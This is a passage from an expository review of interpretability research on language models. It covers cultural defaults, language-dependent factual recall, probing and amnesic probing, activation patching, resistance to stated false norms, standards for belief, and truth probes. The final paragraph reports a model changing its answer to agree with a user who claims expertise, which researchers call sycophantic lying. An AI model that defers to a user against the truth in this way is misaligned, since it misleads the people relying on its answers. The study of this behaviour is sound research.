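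To measure this effect, they wrote questions with two options, one American and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. In the implicit condition, the question was in the local language and mentioned no country. In the explicit condition, it was in English and began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The explicit–implicit localisation gap is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{country named}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{country implied by language}}$$

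Across seven models, the gap for these four countries ranged from 7 percentage points (GPT-4o, Turkey) to 68 (the multilingual model Aya 8B, Bengali). Larger versions of the same model tended to have smaller gaps. Starting the prompt with a single local word, such as the name of a dish, currency or city, closed much of the gap. For Gemma 2 9B in French, this reduced the gap from 34 points to 9.

The models clearly have the information, since a short sentence gets them to express it. It is less clear that the implicit answers are failures. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose the answer that matched the country. For the United States, both conditions were in English.

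| Country | Implied by language | Named |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 63% | 89% |
| France | 55% | 88% |
| Russia | 53% | 88% |
| Turkey | 56% | 92% |
| United States | 52% | 88% |

Veselovsky and colleagues describe models as defaulting to English-centric answers. But all five figures in the middle column are not far above chance, whereas a strong American default would push the first four well below 50% and the last close to 100%. The model answers as if it were unclear which country the question was about. A question about a common name "here" has no correct answer unless the country is known, and French is spoken in many countries besides France.

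GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names when no country was given. Declining is sensible, but it does not count as correct. The gap therefore mainly measures what a model assumes when no country is stated, which is closer to its own leaning than to its knowledge of country facts.

Veselovsky and colleagues also steered Gemma 2 9B towards local answers, using the difference between its mean activations on prompts with and without the sentence naming the country. In one test, they calculated this direction only from questions about people's names. Steering with it raised the share of local answers from 47% to 90% on questions about cities, and from 74% to 80% on a benchmark of cultural facts. Since the direction came from names, it cannot have supplied the facts about cities. It may still have steered the model away from the American option,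 which is enough to produce the local answer when there are only two options. However, the researchers report a similar improvement with options from several cultures.

### Facts available in one language and not another

The language of a question can also affect whether a model gives the right answer, even when there is only one. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025), several models correctly placed the artist Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English or Swahili. The paper's benchmark has about 800 questions on which country a person, city, landmark or festival belongs to, each in 13 languages, for a total of more than 10,000 items.

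All 14 models made fewer errors when the question was in the language associated with the country. Llama 3 70B was wrong 2.4% of the time in that language and 9.9% in others. For Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 10.0% and 45.8%. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that models memorise facts separately in each language.

Guessing would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model recognises 70% of the names in any language, and for the rest guesses the country where people speak the language of the question. It would get no Saudi names wrong in Arabic and 30% of them wrong in English, although it knew the same names in both languages. Ruling this out would require counting how often a model, when asked in Arabic, places people from Nepal or Greece in Saudi Arabia.

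In other cases, the model misidentifies the name. When the researchers asked Llama 3 70B in Hindi where Dijon is, it processed the word as part of "Rio de Janeiro" and answered Brazil without using its knowledge of Dijon.

The mythology study avoids the guessing problem because the prompt names the culture in every language. Its models did 24 points better on Greek figures in English than in modern Greek, and 18 points better on Egyptian figures in English than in Arabic. They did 6 to 7 points better on Finnish and Chinese figures in those figures' own languages than in English. These smaller gaps are little more than noise, since scores on Mesopotamian figures differed by 4 points between two sets of English wordings.

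Success in one language also predicted success in another only weakly. Results on two wordings of a question correlated at 0.57 within a language and 0.29 across languages. In 12 models, five questions in English and five in the other language produced the right name at least once in 50% of cases, compared with 45% for ten questions in English. So changing the language recovers a few names that rewording the question does not.

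*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of a model forming the right answer and then losing it. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 7B replied "Toronto". The logit lens showed the English word "Ottawa" in the model's middle layers, and the mistake appeared only when the last few layers switched to Chinese. The case is clear because the lens decoded the answer itself, rather than a related property such as the culture of a name, and did so on the same prompt that produced the wrong reply.

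Wang and colleagues tested Llama 2 and the small model BLOOM on 2,619 facts in up to 12 languages per model. They compared questions the models answered correctly in every language with those they answered correctly only in English, and identified the late switch of language as the main point of failure. A linear shortcut past the final layers made the answers more accurate and more consistent across languages, which supports this explanation. Both models are several generations old, and English made up 90% of Llama 2's training data, so newer multilingual models may not lose answers in the same way.

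## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can read a property from a model's hidden states even when that property doesn't affect the model's output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), using small networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose its answer. They then probed the trained networks for tense, using new sentences in the past and present. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

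Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings that the networks started with. When the networks started from random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to about 63% (chance is 50%), but it was again the same whether or not tense was useful for the task. Ravichander and colleagues also used an artificial task that depended only on the first letter of two strings, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in networks with fewer units. Networks with spare capacity evidently retain information that their task doesn't require.

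A language model has to predict all kinds of text, so nearly every property, including the country, is probably useful for some predictions, but it may not affect a particular answer. For example, a model may encode that a birthday party takes place in Indonesia and still advise the host to open the present at once. Researchers need interventions to test whether the encoded information affects the answer.

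### Deleting a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) reason in *Amnesic Probing* that if a model uses a property, deleting that property from the hidden states should make the model's predictions worse. Their method has five steps.

1. Fit a linear probe for the property, with weights $w$.
2. Subtract from every hidden state its component along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

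3. Fit a new probe to the cleaned hidden states, delete its direction too, and continue until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the cleaned hidden states to the rest of the model and measure how its predictions change.
5. Repeat the test with the same number of random directions, because deleting anything from a hidden state may do some harm.

In the earlier example with Indonesia and Canada, $w$ was (2, 1). The batik sentence moves from (3, 1) to (0.2, −0.4), and the sentence about shoes moves from (1, 3) to (−1, 2). Every sentence now has a score of 0, so this probe can no longer separate them.

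Elazar and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of BERT, whose hidden states each have 768 numbers. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly when its input included those words.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Directions deleted | Words correct after deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
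| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT uses part-of-speech information to make predictions, since deleting it from the model's representations harms those predictions far more than deleting random directions. A probe can also easily decode where a phrase starts, but deleting that information does no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so this result applies only to the layer they tested.

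They also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance across their six properties. Six properties are too few to establish this, and the accuracies aren't comparable because guessing scores 11% on one property and 86% on another. The phrase result is better evidence because it needs only one comparison.

The method works poorly for properties with many labels. Each round deletes up to one direction per label, so a probe for 75 countries could delete 750 directions in ten rounds. When BERT was predicting masked words, removing information about grammatical relations meant deleting 820 directions, more than a hidden state has. This left nothing in the hidden state, so deleting random directions did exactly the same damage.

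### When deletion damages something else

The probe's direction may also include features that are only correlated with the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the property's own features alone would allow perfect accuracy. A standard linear classifier finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. If a correlated feature also separates the cases nearest to the boundary, using it widens the margin, so the probe gives it some weight.

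Their example is about gender and profession, but the same thing could happen with countries. Suppose a hidden state has one number for how religious a text is and another for whether it is about Indonesia (positive) or Canada (negative). If the Indonesian training texts are more religious, the probe might learn the weights (1, 2) instead of (0, 1). The values below are invented.

| Text | Before deletion | After deletion |
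|---|---|---|
| Religious text about Indonesia | (1, 3) | (−0.4, 0.2) |
| Equally religious text about Canada | (1, −3) | (2, −1) |

A model that used only the first number, and not the country, would treat the two texts alike before the deletion, but would treat one as secular and the other as very religious afterwards. A researcher who saw this change would wrongly conclude that the model had been using the country. The deletion also fails to remove the country, because the second number still differs between the texts.

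In experiments on four data sets, Kumar and colleagues found that deletion removed more of the useful features as their correlation with the unwanted property grew, until the classifier did no better than chance. They name amnesic probing as one of the affected methods. As a partial safeguard, Elazar and colleagues give the model the deleted labels back and retrain its final step. This restored BERT's accuracy for most properties, but for grammatical relations accuracy reached only 73.8%, so the deletion had removed other information too. Countries are a hard case for this method because they differ in religion, wealth, region and language all at once.

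### Patching through an unused path

Activation patching has a related weakness when researchers replace only one direction of a hidden state. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

In a normal run, only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first contains $x$ but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected but always 0. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches a normal run on 5, although the patch never changes the third unit. The first unit differs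 between the two runs, and the patch carries that difference into the second.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real models. Patching one direction in a feed-forward layer of GPT-2 XL could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the output, and patching the layer's entire activation had almost no effect. They also showed that a popular method of editing facts is nearly equivalent to such a patch, which would explain why edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

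In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and consider these directions a real feature of how networks represent information. When they apply the test of removing the disconnected part to the third unit, which everyone agrees is genuine, the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8, so the test flags that unit too. The 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length. Rescaling that part to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5 for both the genuine direction and the combined one, so the test cannot distinguish them in this network with or without rescaling.

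Wu and colleagues also object that one of the supposed illusions in GPT-2 Small changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while a residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine changed it in 74.8%. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer for patching because every later layer has to read from it, so no path can bypass the patch. But patching it in a late layer, as in the mythology study, may only copy a finished answer.

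### True and false norms in 75 countries

*The Culture Within* (October 2026) combines probes with interventions on a much larger scale than other work on culture. Arif and colleagues used a language model to turn the customs in Cultural Atlas into 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries, including the one about the Indonesian present. Each scenario comes with a true norm, which states the documented custom, and a false norm, which states the reverse. The tested models wrote free-form advice, and two other language models judged whether it matched the documented custom. Human annotators agreed with each judge about 86% of the time.

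| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario only | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| With the country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| With the country and the true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| With the country and the false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

A model resists a false norm if its advice still matches the documented custom. All three models did worse when given a false norm than when given no information about the country.

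To see how the models represent countries, Arif and colleagues measured how far the hidden state before the answer moves when the prompt names the country:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{country}} - h_{\text{no country}} \rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{no country}} \rVert}$$

Naming the United States moved it least in all three models, with a shift 52 to 73% as large as the average for countries outside the English-speaking group. Naming a country also tended to improve accuracy more when it caused a larger shift, with correlations of 0.56 for Llama, 0.49 for Gemma and 0.65 for Qwen. Both results suggest that the models default to something close to the United States when the prompt names no country. The default is not equally close to every English-speaking country, since 30 countries had smaller shifts than New Zealand in Gemma.

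They then averaged the hidden states for each country and compared the distances between these averages with the distances between countries in the World Values Survey. Over 903 pairs of countries, the correlations were 0.34 for Llama, 0.28 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. Controlling for geography lowered them to 0.25, 0.23 and 0.44. But each country has its own scenarios, so two countries may look alike because their scenarios concern similar customs. Repeating the comparison without the country's name in the prompts would show how much the name contributes.

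### Predicting resistance before the answer begins

Arif and colleagues also fitted a ridge probe to the hidden state just before the answer, to predict whether the model would resist the false norm. They kept scenarios with the same norm in the same fold so that the probe could not succeed by memorising norms. They replaced each score with its rank among scenarios from the same country, because Llama's resistance ranged from 6.5% to 30.1% across countries and a probe could otherwise have scored well just by recognising the country.

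| What the probe reads | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts of the full prompt | 0.652 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| Hidden state, country but no norm | 0.622 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| Hidden state, false norm but no country | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.844 |
| Hidden state, full prompt | 0.791 | 0.841 | 0.917 |

These AUROC values show that the outcome is largely predictable before the model generates any text, and that the prompt's wording explains only part of this. Most of the signal appears once the model has processed the norm, and the country adds 0.045 to 0.073 to the AUROC. A probe trained to predict whether a model will follow a true norm also predicts whether it will follow a false one, with average AUROCs of 0.742, 0.787 and 0.879. The hidden state therefore seems to encode whether the model will follow the norm more than whether its answer will be correct.

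A model may follow a false norm because it lacks knowledge of the custom or because the norm overrides that knowledge. The probe can't distinguish these cases, since the outcome could be decodable in advance in both. The scores barely changed when Arif and colleagues kept only scenarios that the model answered correctly from the country alone, so the probe does more than detect whether the model has the knowledge. But it still doesn't show how a false norm affects that knowledge.

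### Blocking the false norm

To test this, they stopped the model from reading the norm while it answered. In attention knockout, they zeroed attention to the words of the norm from every position after the user's message. The norm stays in the prompt, but the answer cannot draw on it directly. Knockout was impossible in most of Qwen's layers, so they also used erasure, which replaces the hidden states at the words of the norm with the average hidden state across the scenario.

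In a sample of 400 scenarios, knockout in all layers raised resistance from 18.0% to 58.0% in Llama and from 14.2% to 66.5% in Gemma. Without any norm in the prompt, Llama gave the documented answer 58.8% of the time and Gemma 68.0%, so blocking the norm removed almost all of its effect. Blocking an equally long stretch of the scenario did not increase resistance.

The next table divides the sample by whether the model had answered correctly from the country alone. For Qwen, the sample was 200 scenarios.

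| Resistance to the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct from the country alone** | | | |
| No intervention | 25.5% | 17.6% | 53.3% |
| Norm blocked in all layers | 88.9% | 85.7% | – |
| Norm erased in an early layer | 84.7% | 86.0% | 93.4% |
| **Incorrect from the country alone** | | | |
| No intervention | 7.3% | 7.0% | 27.1% |
| Norm blocked in all layers | 13.9% | 25.8% | – |
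| Norm erased in an early layer | 27.3% | 30.5% | 22.9% |

Arif and colleagues conclude that the false norm overrides the models' knowledge without removing it. If the knowledge had been absent, hiding the norm could not have restored the right answer. Hiding it mostly did not produce the right answer on scenarios that the models got wrong when given only the country.

The two groups differ partly because of how the researchers formed them. Blocking the norm makes the prompt almost equivalent to one that names only the country, and the first group contains exactly the scenarios that the model answered correctly on that prompt. The country's name also comes before the norm, so the norm cannot have changed the hidden states over the name. The correct answers without a norm had already shown that the model had the knowledge.

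Blocking the norm only in layers 12 to 15 of Llama's 32 layers raised resistance in the first group to 66.0%, even though later layers could still read it. Blocking it in four later layers made almost no difference. Over the whole sample, blocking it in eight of Llama's attention heads had nearly the same effect as blocking it in layers 12 to 15. In Gemma, the eight most important heads accounted for only about a fifth of the effect.

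"Overridden" can also mean two things. A model may work out the documented custom and then discard it, or it may accept the norm and never retrieve the custom. Blocking the norm has the same effect in either case. Arif and colleagues have some separate evidence on whether the models compare the norm with the country. They calculated

$$I = h_{\text{country + norm}} - h_{\text{country}} - h_{\text{norm}} + h_{\text{neither}}$$

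which is zero if the effects of the country and the norm simply add up. They found the average difference in $I$ between false and true norms and measured how far each scenario moved in that direction. This predicted resistance fairly well in Qwen (AUROC 0.731) but hardly at all in Llama and Gemma (0.575 each). Llama and Gemma therefore probably consult their knowledge of the country very little once the prompt states a norm.

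### Guides, hearsay and doubt

How the prompt presents a false norm strongly affects whether models accept it. Arif and colleagues kept the wording of the norm fixed and changed only the text around it.

| Presentation of the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "According to a guide to local customs" | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| No source | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| "Someone told me this" | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
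| Followed by "I am not sure this is right" | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

Qwen's advantage disappears when the norm comes from a guide. Arif and colleagues infer that how closely models follow a norm depends on how much authority the prompt gives it, and warn that models are therefore especially likely to follow errors in retrieved documents. But deferring to a guide is not unreasonable in itself, since the study's own answers come from one.

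The high figures for doubt probably reflect more than recovered knowledge. When the user doubted a norm, Qwen resisted 91% of the time, but it gave the documented answer only about 75% of the time when the prompt named just the country. The user's doubt identifies the behaviour at issue, so the model can give the documented answer by recommending the opposite of what the user suggests, even if it knows nothing about the country.

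### Training models to resist

Fine-tuning the models on correct answers from the country alone improved those answers but made the models more likely to accept false norms. Llama's rate of documented answers on countries used in training rose from 58.6% to 70.4%, while its resistance to false norms fell from 17.3% to 5.7%. When Arif and colleagues added examples that correct false norms, resistance rose to 85.4% in Llama, 87.6% in Gemma and 92.4% in Qwen. Resistance was just as high for eight countries left out of training. Arif and colleagues conclude that the models learned how to handle stated norms rather than learning facts about particular countries.

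Other results in the study raise doubts about how much the retrained models use the country to judge a norm. After retraining, Llama gave the documented answer 70.1% of the time when given only the country, but resisted false norms 85.4% of the time, so seeing a false norm helped it. Even without the country's name, it gave the documented answer about 80% of the time, whether the norm was true or false. It may have learned what kinds of custom Cultural Atlas usually describes, or how the invented norms tend to be worded. Training a classifier on only the norm sentences would show how well the wording separates true norms from false ones.

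The training also had side effects. Answers with a true norm became 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate, and Llama followed requests from people in the scenario, such as a host's request to keep shoes on, only 25.6% of the time, down from 74.9% before training. Adding requests to the training examples raised the rate to 100%, but those requests all had a similar form, so the model may not handle other phrasings as well.

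The study covers three open models with up to 27 billion parameters, in English. Larger models may resist more. The study treats each country as having one set of customs and takes all the customs from one guide. Human annotators checked whether a sample of scenarios matched the documented norms, but not whether people in the country follow those norms.

### What steering proves

If steering along a probe's direction changes the model's output, later layers can respond to that direction. But this does not show that the model relies on the direction when nobody is steering it. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a three-unit network.

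| Direction | Can a probe read $x$ from it? | Does steering along it change the output? | Does it carry $x$ to the output in ordinary runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | yes | no | no |
| Second unit | no | yes | no |
| Third unit | yes | yes | yes |
| First and second units combined | yes | yes | no |

The last direction passes both tests. It would also pass amnesic probing, because deleting it changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output from 1 to 0. Only deleting both units completely, which leaves the output at 1, shows that the network doesn't need them. Wu and colleagues would dispute the final "no", because they consider the combined direction part of another valid description of the same network.

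A direction that steers a model successfully may still represent more than the intended property. For example, steering towards self-expression values also moved models along the other axis of the cultural map. Successful steering doesn't show where a fact is stored either, because the rest of the model supplies the details, as in steering towards Thailand.

A failed steering experiment is also inconclusive. In Qwen, Arif and colleagues found a single sparse autoencoder feature that predicted resistance with an AUROC of at least 0.83. Switching it on raised resistance only from 46.2% to 49.5%, and switching it off changed nothing. The feature may merely reflect a decision that many other directions encode.

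Apart from such features, the interventions in *The Culture Within* change the words of the prompt rather than a direction found by a probe, so they show that the models use the stated norm but not that they use what the resistance probe reads. A more direct test for country information would take two prompts that differ only in the country, such as Indonesia and Canada, and swap the components of their hidden states along the probe's direction in the residual stream. Swapping keeps the change within the range that occurs in ordinary processing. The test would give good evidence that the model uses the country information the probe reads if the advice about the gift switched to the other country's custom, while swaps along random directions and along directions for wealth or religion had little effect.

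## From decodable information to belief

A model might hold and use information about a country without believing anything about it. "Surabaya is in Indonesia" and "Surabaya is not in Indonesia" are both about Indonesia, so a country probe should return the same answer for both. Believing the first means taking it to be true and rejecting the second. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask whether a language model has an internal marker that tags a claim as true or false, or attaches a degree of confidence to it, and whether the model uses that marker when generating text.

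Sceptics object that a language model only predicts the next token and so cannot have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that the goal of a system's training does not determine how the system reaches that goal. Evolution favours reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things as a by-product. A model could track the truth because doing so helps it predict text, and only experiments can show whether any model does.

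### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the marker is mostly right about claims that the model should know and the researcher can check, such as "Surabaya is in Indonesia". This excludes claims like "Indonesia's economy would grow faster with lower tariffs", which have no agreed label. But restricting the test to settled claims makes it hard to distinguish truth from properties that coincide with it, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. A marker of Western opinion would pass an accuracy test on the locations of Indonesian cities. It would fail only on claims that Westerners get wrong, which test sets rarely contain.

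Coherence means that the readings fit together logically. If the marker gives "Surabaya is in Indonesia" a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation about 0.1, a paraphrase about 0.9, and "Surabaya is in Indonesia and Banff is in Canada" no more than 0.9. A researcher can check this without knowing whether the claims are true, for instance when they concern whether unemployment rose in a small district. But coherence alone is not enough to show belief, because a marker that tracks "true according to the Indonesian government" can also be coherent.

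Uniformity means that the same probe can read a model's representation of truth across subjects. A probe fitted to city locations should also work for customs and unemployment rates. Otherwise, researchers couldn't use it to find out what a model believes when they don't know the answer themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth separately for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single belief-like state for a probe to find.

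Use means that the marker affects the output in the way a belief should. If researchers shift the hidden state for "hosts in Indonesia open presents later" towards falsehood, using an intervention like those in the previous section, the model's advice to the host at the birthday party should get worse. This is harder to test than the use of grammatical information, because the effect of a belief also depends on the task. For example, a model writing a comedy about a tactless host would use the same belief to make him open his presents immediately.

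### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

The search for an inner marker of belief conflicts with a common view of what belief is. On a dispositional account, to believe that Indonesian hosts open presents later is just to be disposed to speak, reason and act as if they do. Decision theorists similarly derive beliefs from choices. Someone who would rather have a dollar if P is true than a dollar if Q is true thinks P more likely. On the dispositional account, a model has the belief about presents, whatever its hidden states look like, if it describes the custom correctly, leaves the opening of presents out of a party schedule and corrects a guest who has it wrong.

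Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief require no inner representation, but they reply that the evidence available for language models differs from the evidence available for people. A language model cannot collect on a bet, may have no preferences, and does little except output text. However, researchers can inspect and alter every number inside it, which nobody can do with a person.

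This is a good reason to use probes, but it leaves open what belief is. Even if researchers never found a general truth direction, a defender of the dispositional account could still say the model has beliefs. A model can also have only some of the relevant dispositions. In the study of stated norms, some models described a custom correctly but abandoned it once the prompt stated the reverse.

A disposition to give one particular answer is too little to count as belief, as an experiment by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, illustrates. They had the small model Qwen3 4B write several lines about an arithmetic question before giving a verdict. At every token they calculated

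$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

which is the model's preference between the two verdicts if it had to give one immediately. The preference settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared. When the task was to compare two sums, the model was right 84.4% of the time, but the preference just before the verdict matched the verdict every time, including the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to call $\delta$ a truth detector or a measure of belief. A probe that predicts a model's answers about Indonesia may likewise be detecting only the coming answer.

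### Two ways to find a truth direction

Truth probes are the main attempt to find a marker like the one Herrmann and Levinstein describe. They predict from a hidden state whether a statement is true.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to avoid labels, because people cannot always label correctly. For a question such as "Is Surabaya in Indonesia?", their method makes one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". It subtracts the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the answer word. A linear probe then gives the probabilities $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ that the two texts are true. Its weights minimise

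$$L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \left[\, p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-) \,\right]^2 + \min\{p_i^+, p_i^-\}^2 \right)$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate.

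Across five models and ten data sets, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a logistic probe trained with labels. In one model, a prompt that began with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method seemed to have found information in the model that remained accurate even as the model's answers got worse.

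In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used labels and much simpler statements, many of the form "The city of [name] is in [country]". Their truth direction is the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. To separate truth from likely wording, they included negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is France, which makes the sentence false. In the largest Llama 2 model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was therefore 0.85 for plain city statements and −0.63 for negated ones.

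Probes fitted to comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") also worked on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares them with a text baseline that uses only short word sequences. After training on both "larger" and "smaller" statements, the baseline classified about 49% of the Spanish statements correctly, and the probes for two Llama 2 models about 97%. But after training on "larger" statements alone, the baseline got every "smaller" statement wrong, presumably because it had learned to label sentences that begin with a big number as true. The probe for the 13-billion-parameter model got only 7% of the "smaller" statements right, and the probe for the 70-billion-parameter model only 55%.

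Marks and Tegmark also showed that adding the probe's direction to a model's hidden states could make the model treat false statements as true. A direction fitted to likely and unlikely text, without truth labels, often had a large effect too. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because they used simple, uncontroversial statements, they cannot distinguish truth from being "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

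### Negations, random words and Alice's opinion

The first well-known failure of truth probes involved negation. Herrmann and Levinstein describe earlier work in which they tested published probes whose training statements contained no negations. On a set of common facts, adding negated statements lowered the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences. A probe that detects whether "Paris" and "France" belong together will do well on "Paris is the capital of France" but misclassify "Paris is not the capital of France". The unsupervised method also failed under negation, although its loss function is based on consistency between opposites.

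Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss function doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no feature $h$ of the questions, such as whether the question mentions an Asian country. Let the probe give the "Yes" text the probability $h$ and the "No" text $1 - h$. Then

$$\left[\, h - (1 - (1 - h)) \,\right]^2 = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0$$

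so the loss is as low as it can be, although the probe has ignored the answers to the questions. The theorem does not guarantee that a linear probe can express such a feature. But by Cover's count, a linear probe can come very close for almost any feature if there are fewer texts than dimensions. What the method finds then depends on which feature is most prominent in the hidden states.

Their experiments support this. When they ended each prompt about a film review with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the probes' accuracy at predicting the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the probes separated the two words perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character named Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third version, the prompt described Alice's general position without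 stating her view of each text. Almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, then learned her opinion on the texts that position concerned.

The Alice example is the more worrying one for studies of countries, because text about customs is full of views attributed to people such as travellers, guides and officials. A model that predicts this text well has to represent what each of them thinks, whether or not its own answers would match their views.

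### How far truth directions generalise

*How well do truth probes generalise?* later tested truth probes on many more kinds of statement. It fitted about 1,500 probes to Llama 2 13B, using 18 data sets, and tested each one on the data sets it was not trained on. In the middle and late layers, 36% of the probes reached at least 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the target data. This measure is generous, because if the best probe is right 60% of the time, guessing achieves 83% of its accuracy. The author also found that most of the probes that transferred well measured more than how likely a text is, but agreed in the comments that this finding does not distinguish truth from what people think.

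Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, explain part of why probes can fail on negated statements. They trained a separate probe on plain city statements at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 on, the probes had almost perfect AUROC on new plain statements. On negated statements, AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning the probes ranked nearly every false statement above every true one, but the middle-layer probes worked on both kinds. A study of a single layer could therefore find that probes generalize to negation or that they don't, depending on the layer.

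Harder statements remained a problem even in the later layers. One set contained claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these claims reached an AUROC of 0.82, while a probe trained on lists of two cities reached 0.57. Both sets require the same kind of knowledge about where cities are, so the result is poor by the standard of uniformity. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model itself could answer the counting questions.

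They also found that the probe's direction changes when the prompt asks "Is the following correct?" before the statement. For simple city statements, the directions with and without the question were almost at right angles. This sounds worse than it may be, because ordinary angles between probes can mislead. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compare two probes $w_A$ and $w_B$ with a formula that takes account of how the hidden states vary:

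$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data. If the hidden states vary only in their first coordinate, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) rank all texts identically and have a weighted similarity of 1, although their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8. In the experiments, weighted similarity predicted how well one probe works on another's data with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. The better evidence from Poulis and colleagues is that probes fitted on prompts without the question also lost accuracy at some layers when the prompt included it.

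Ying and colleagues probed Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. The researchers call this sycophantic lying, but a model that defers to a user who claims a doctorate in mathematics may have changed its belief, and then a truth probe would have no lie to detect.

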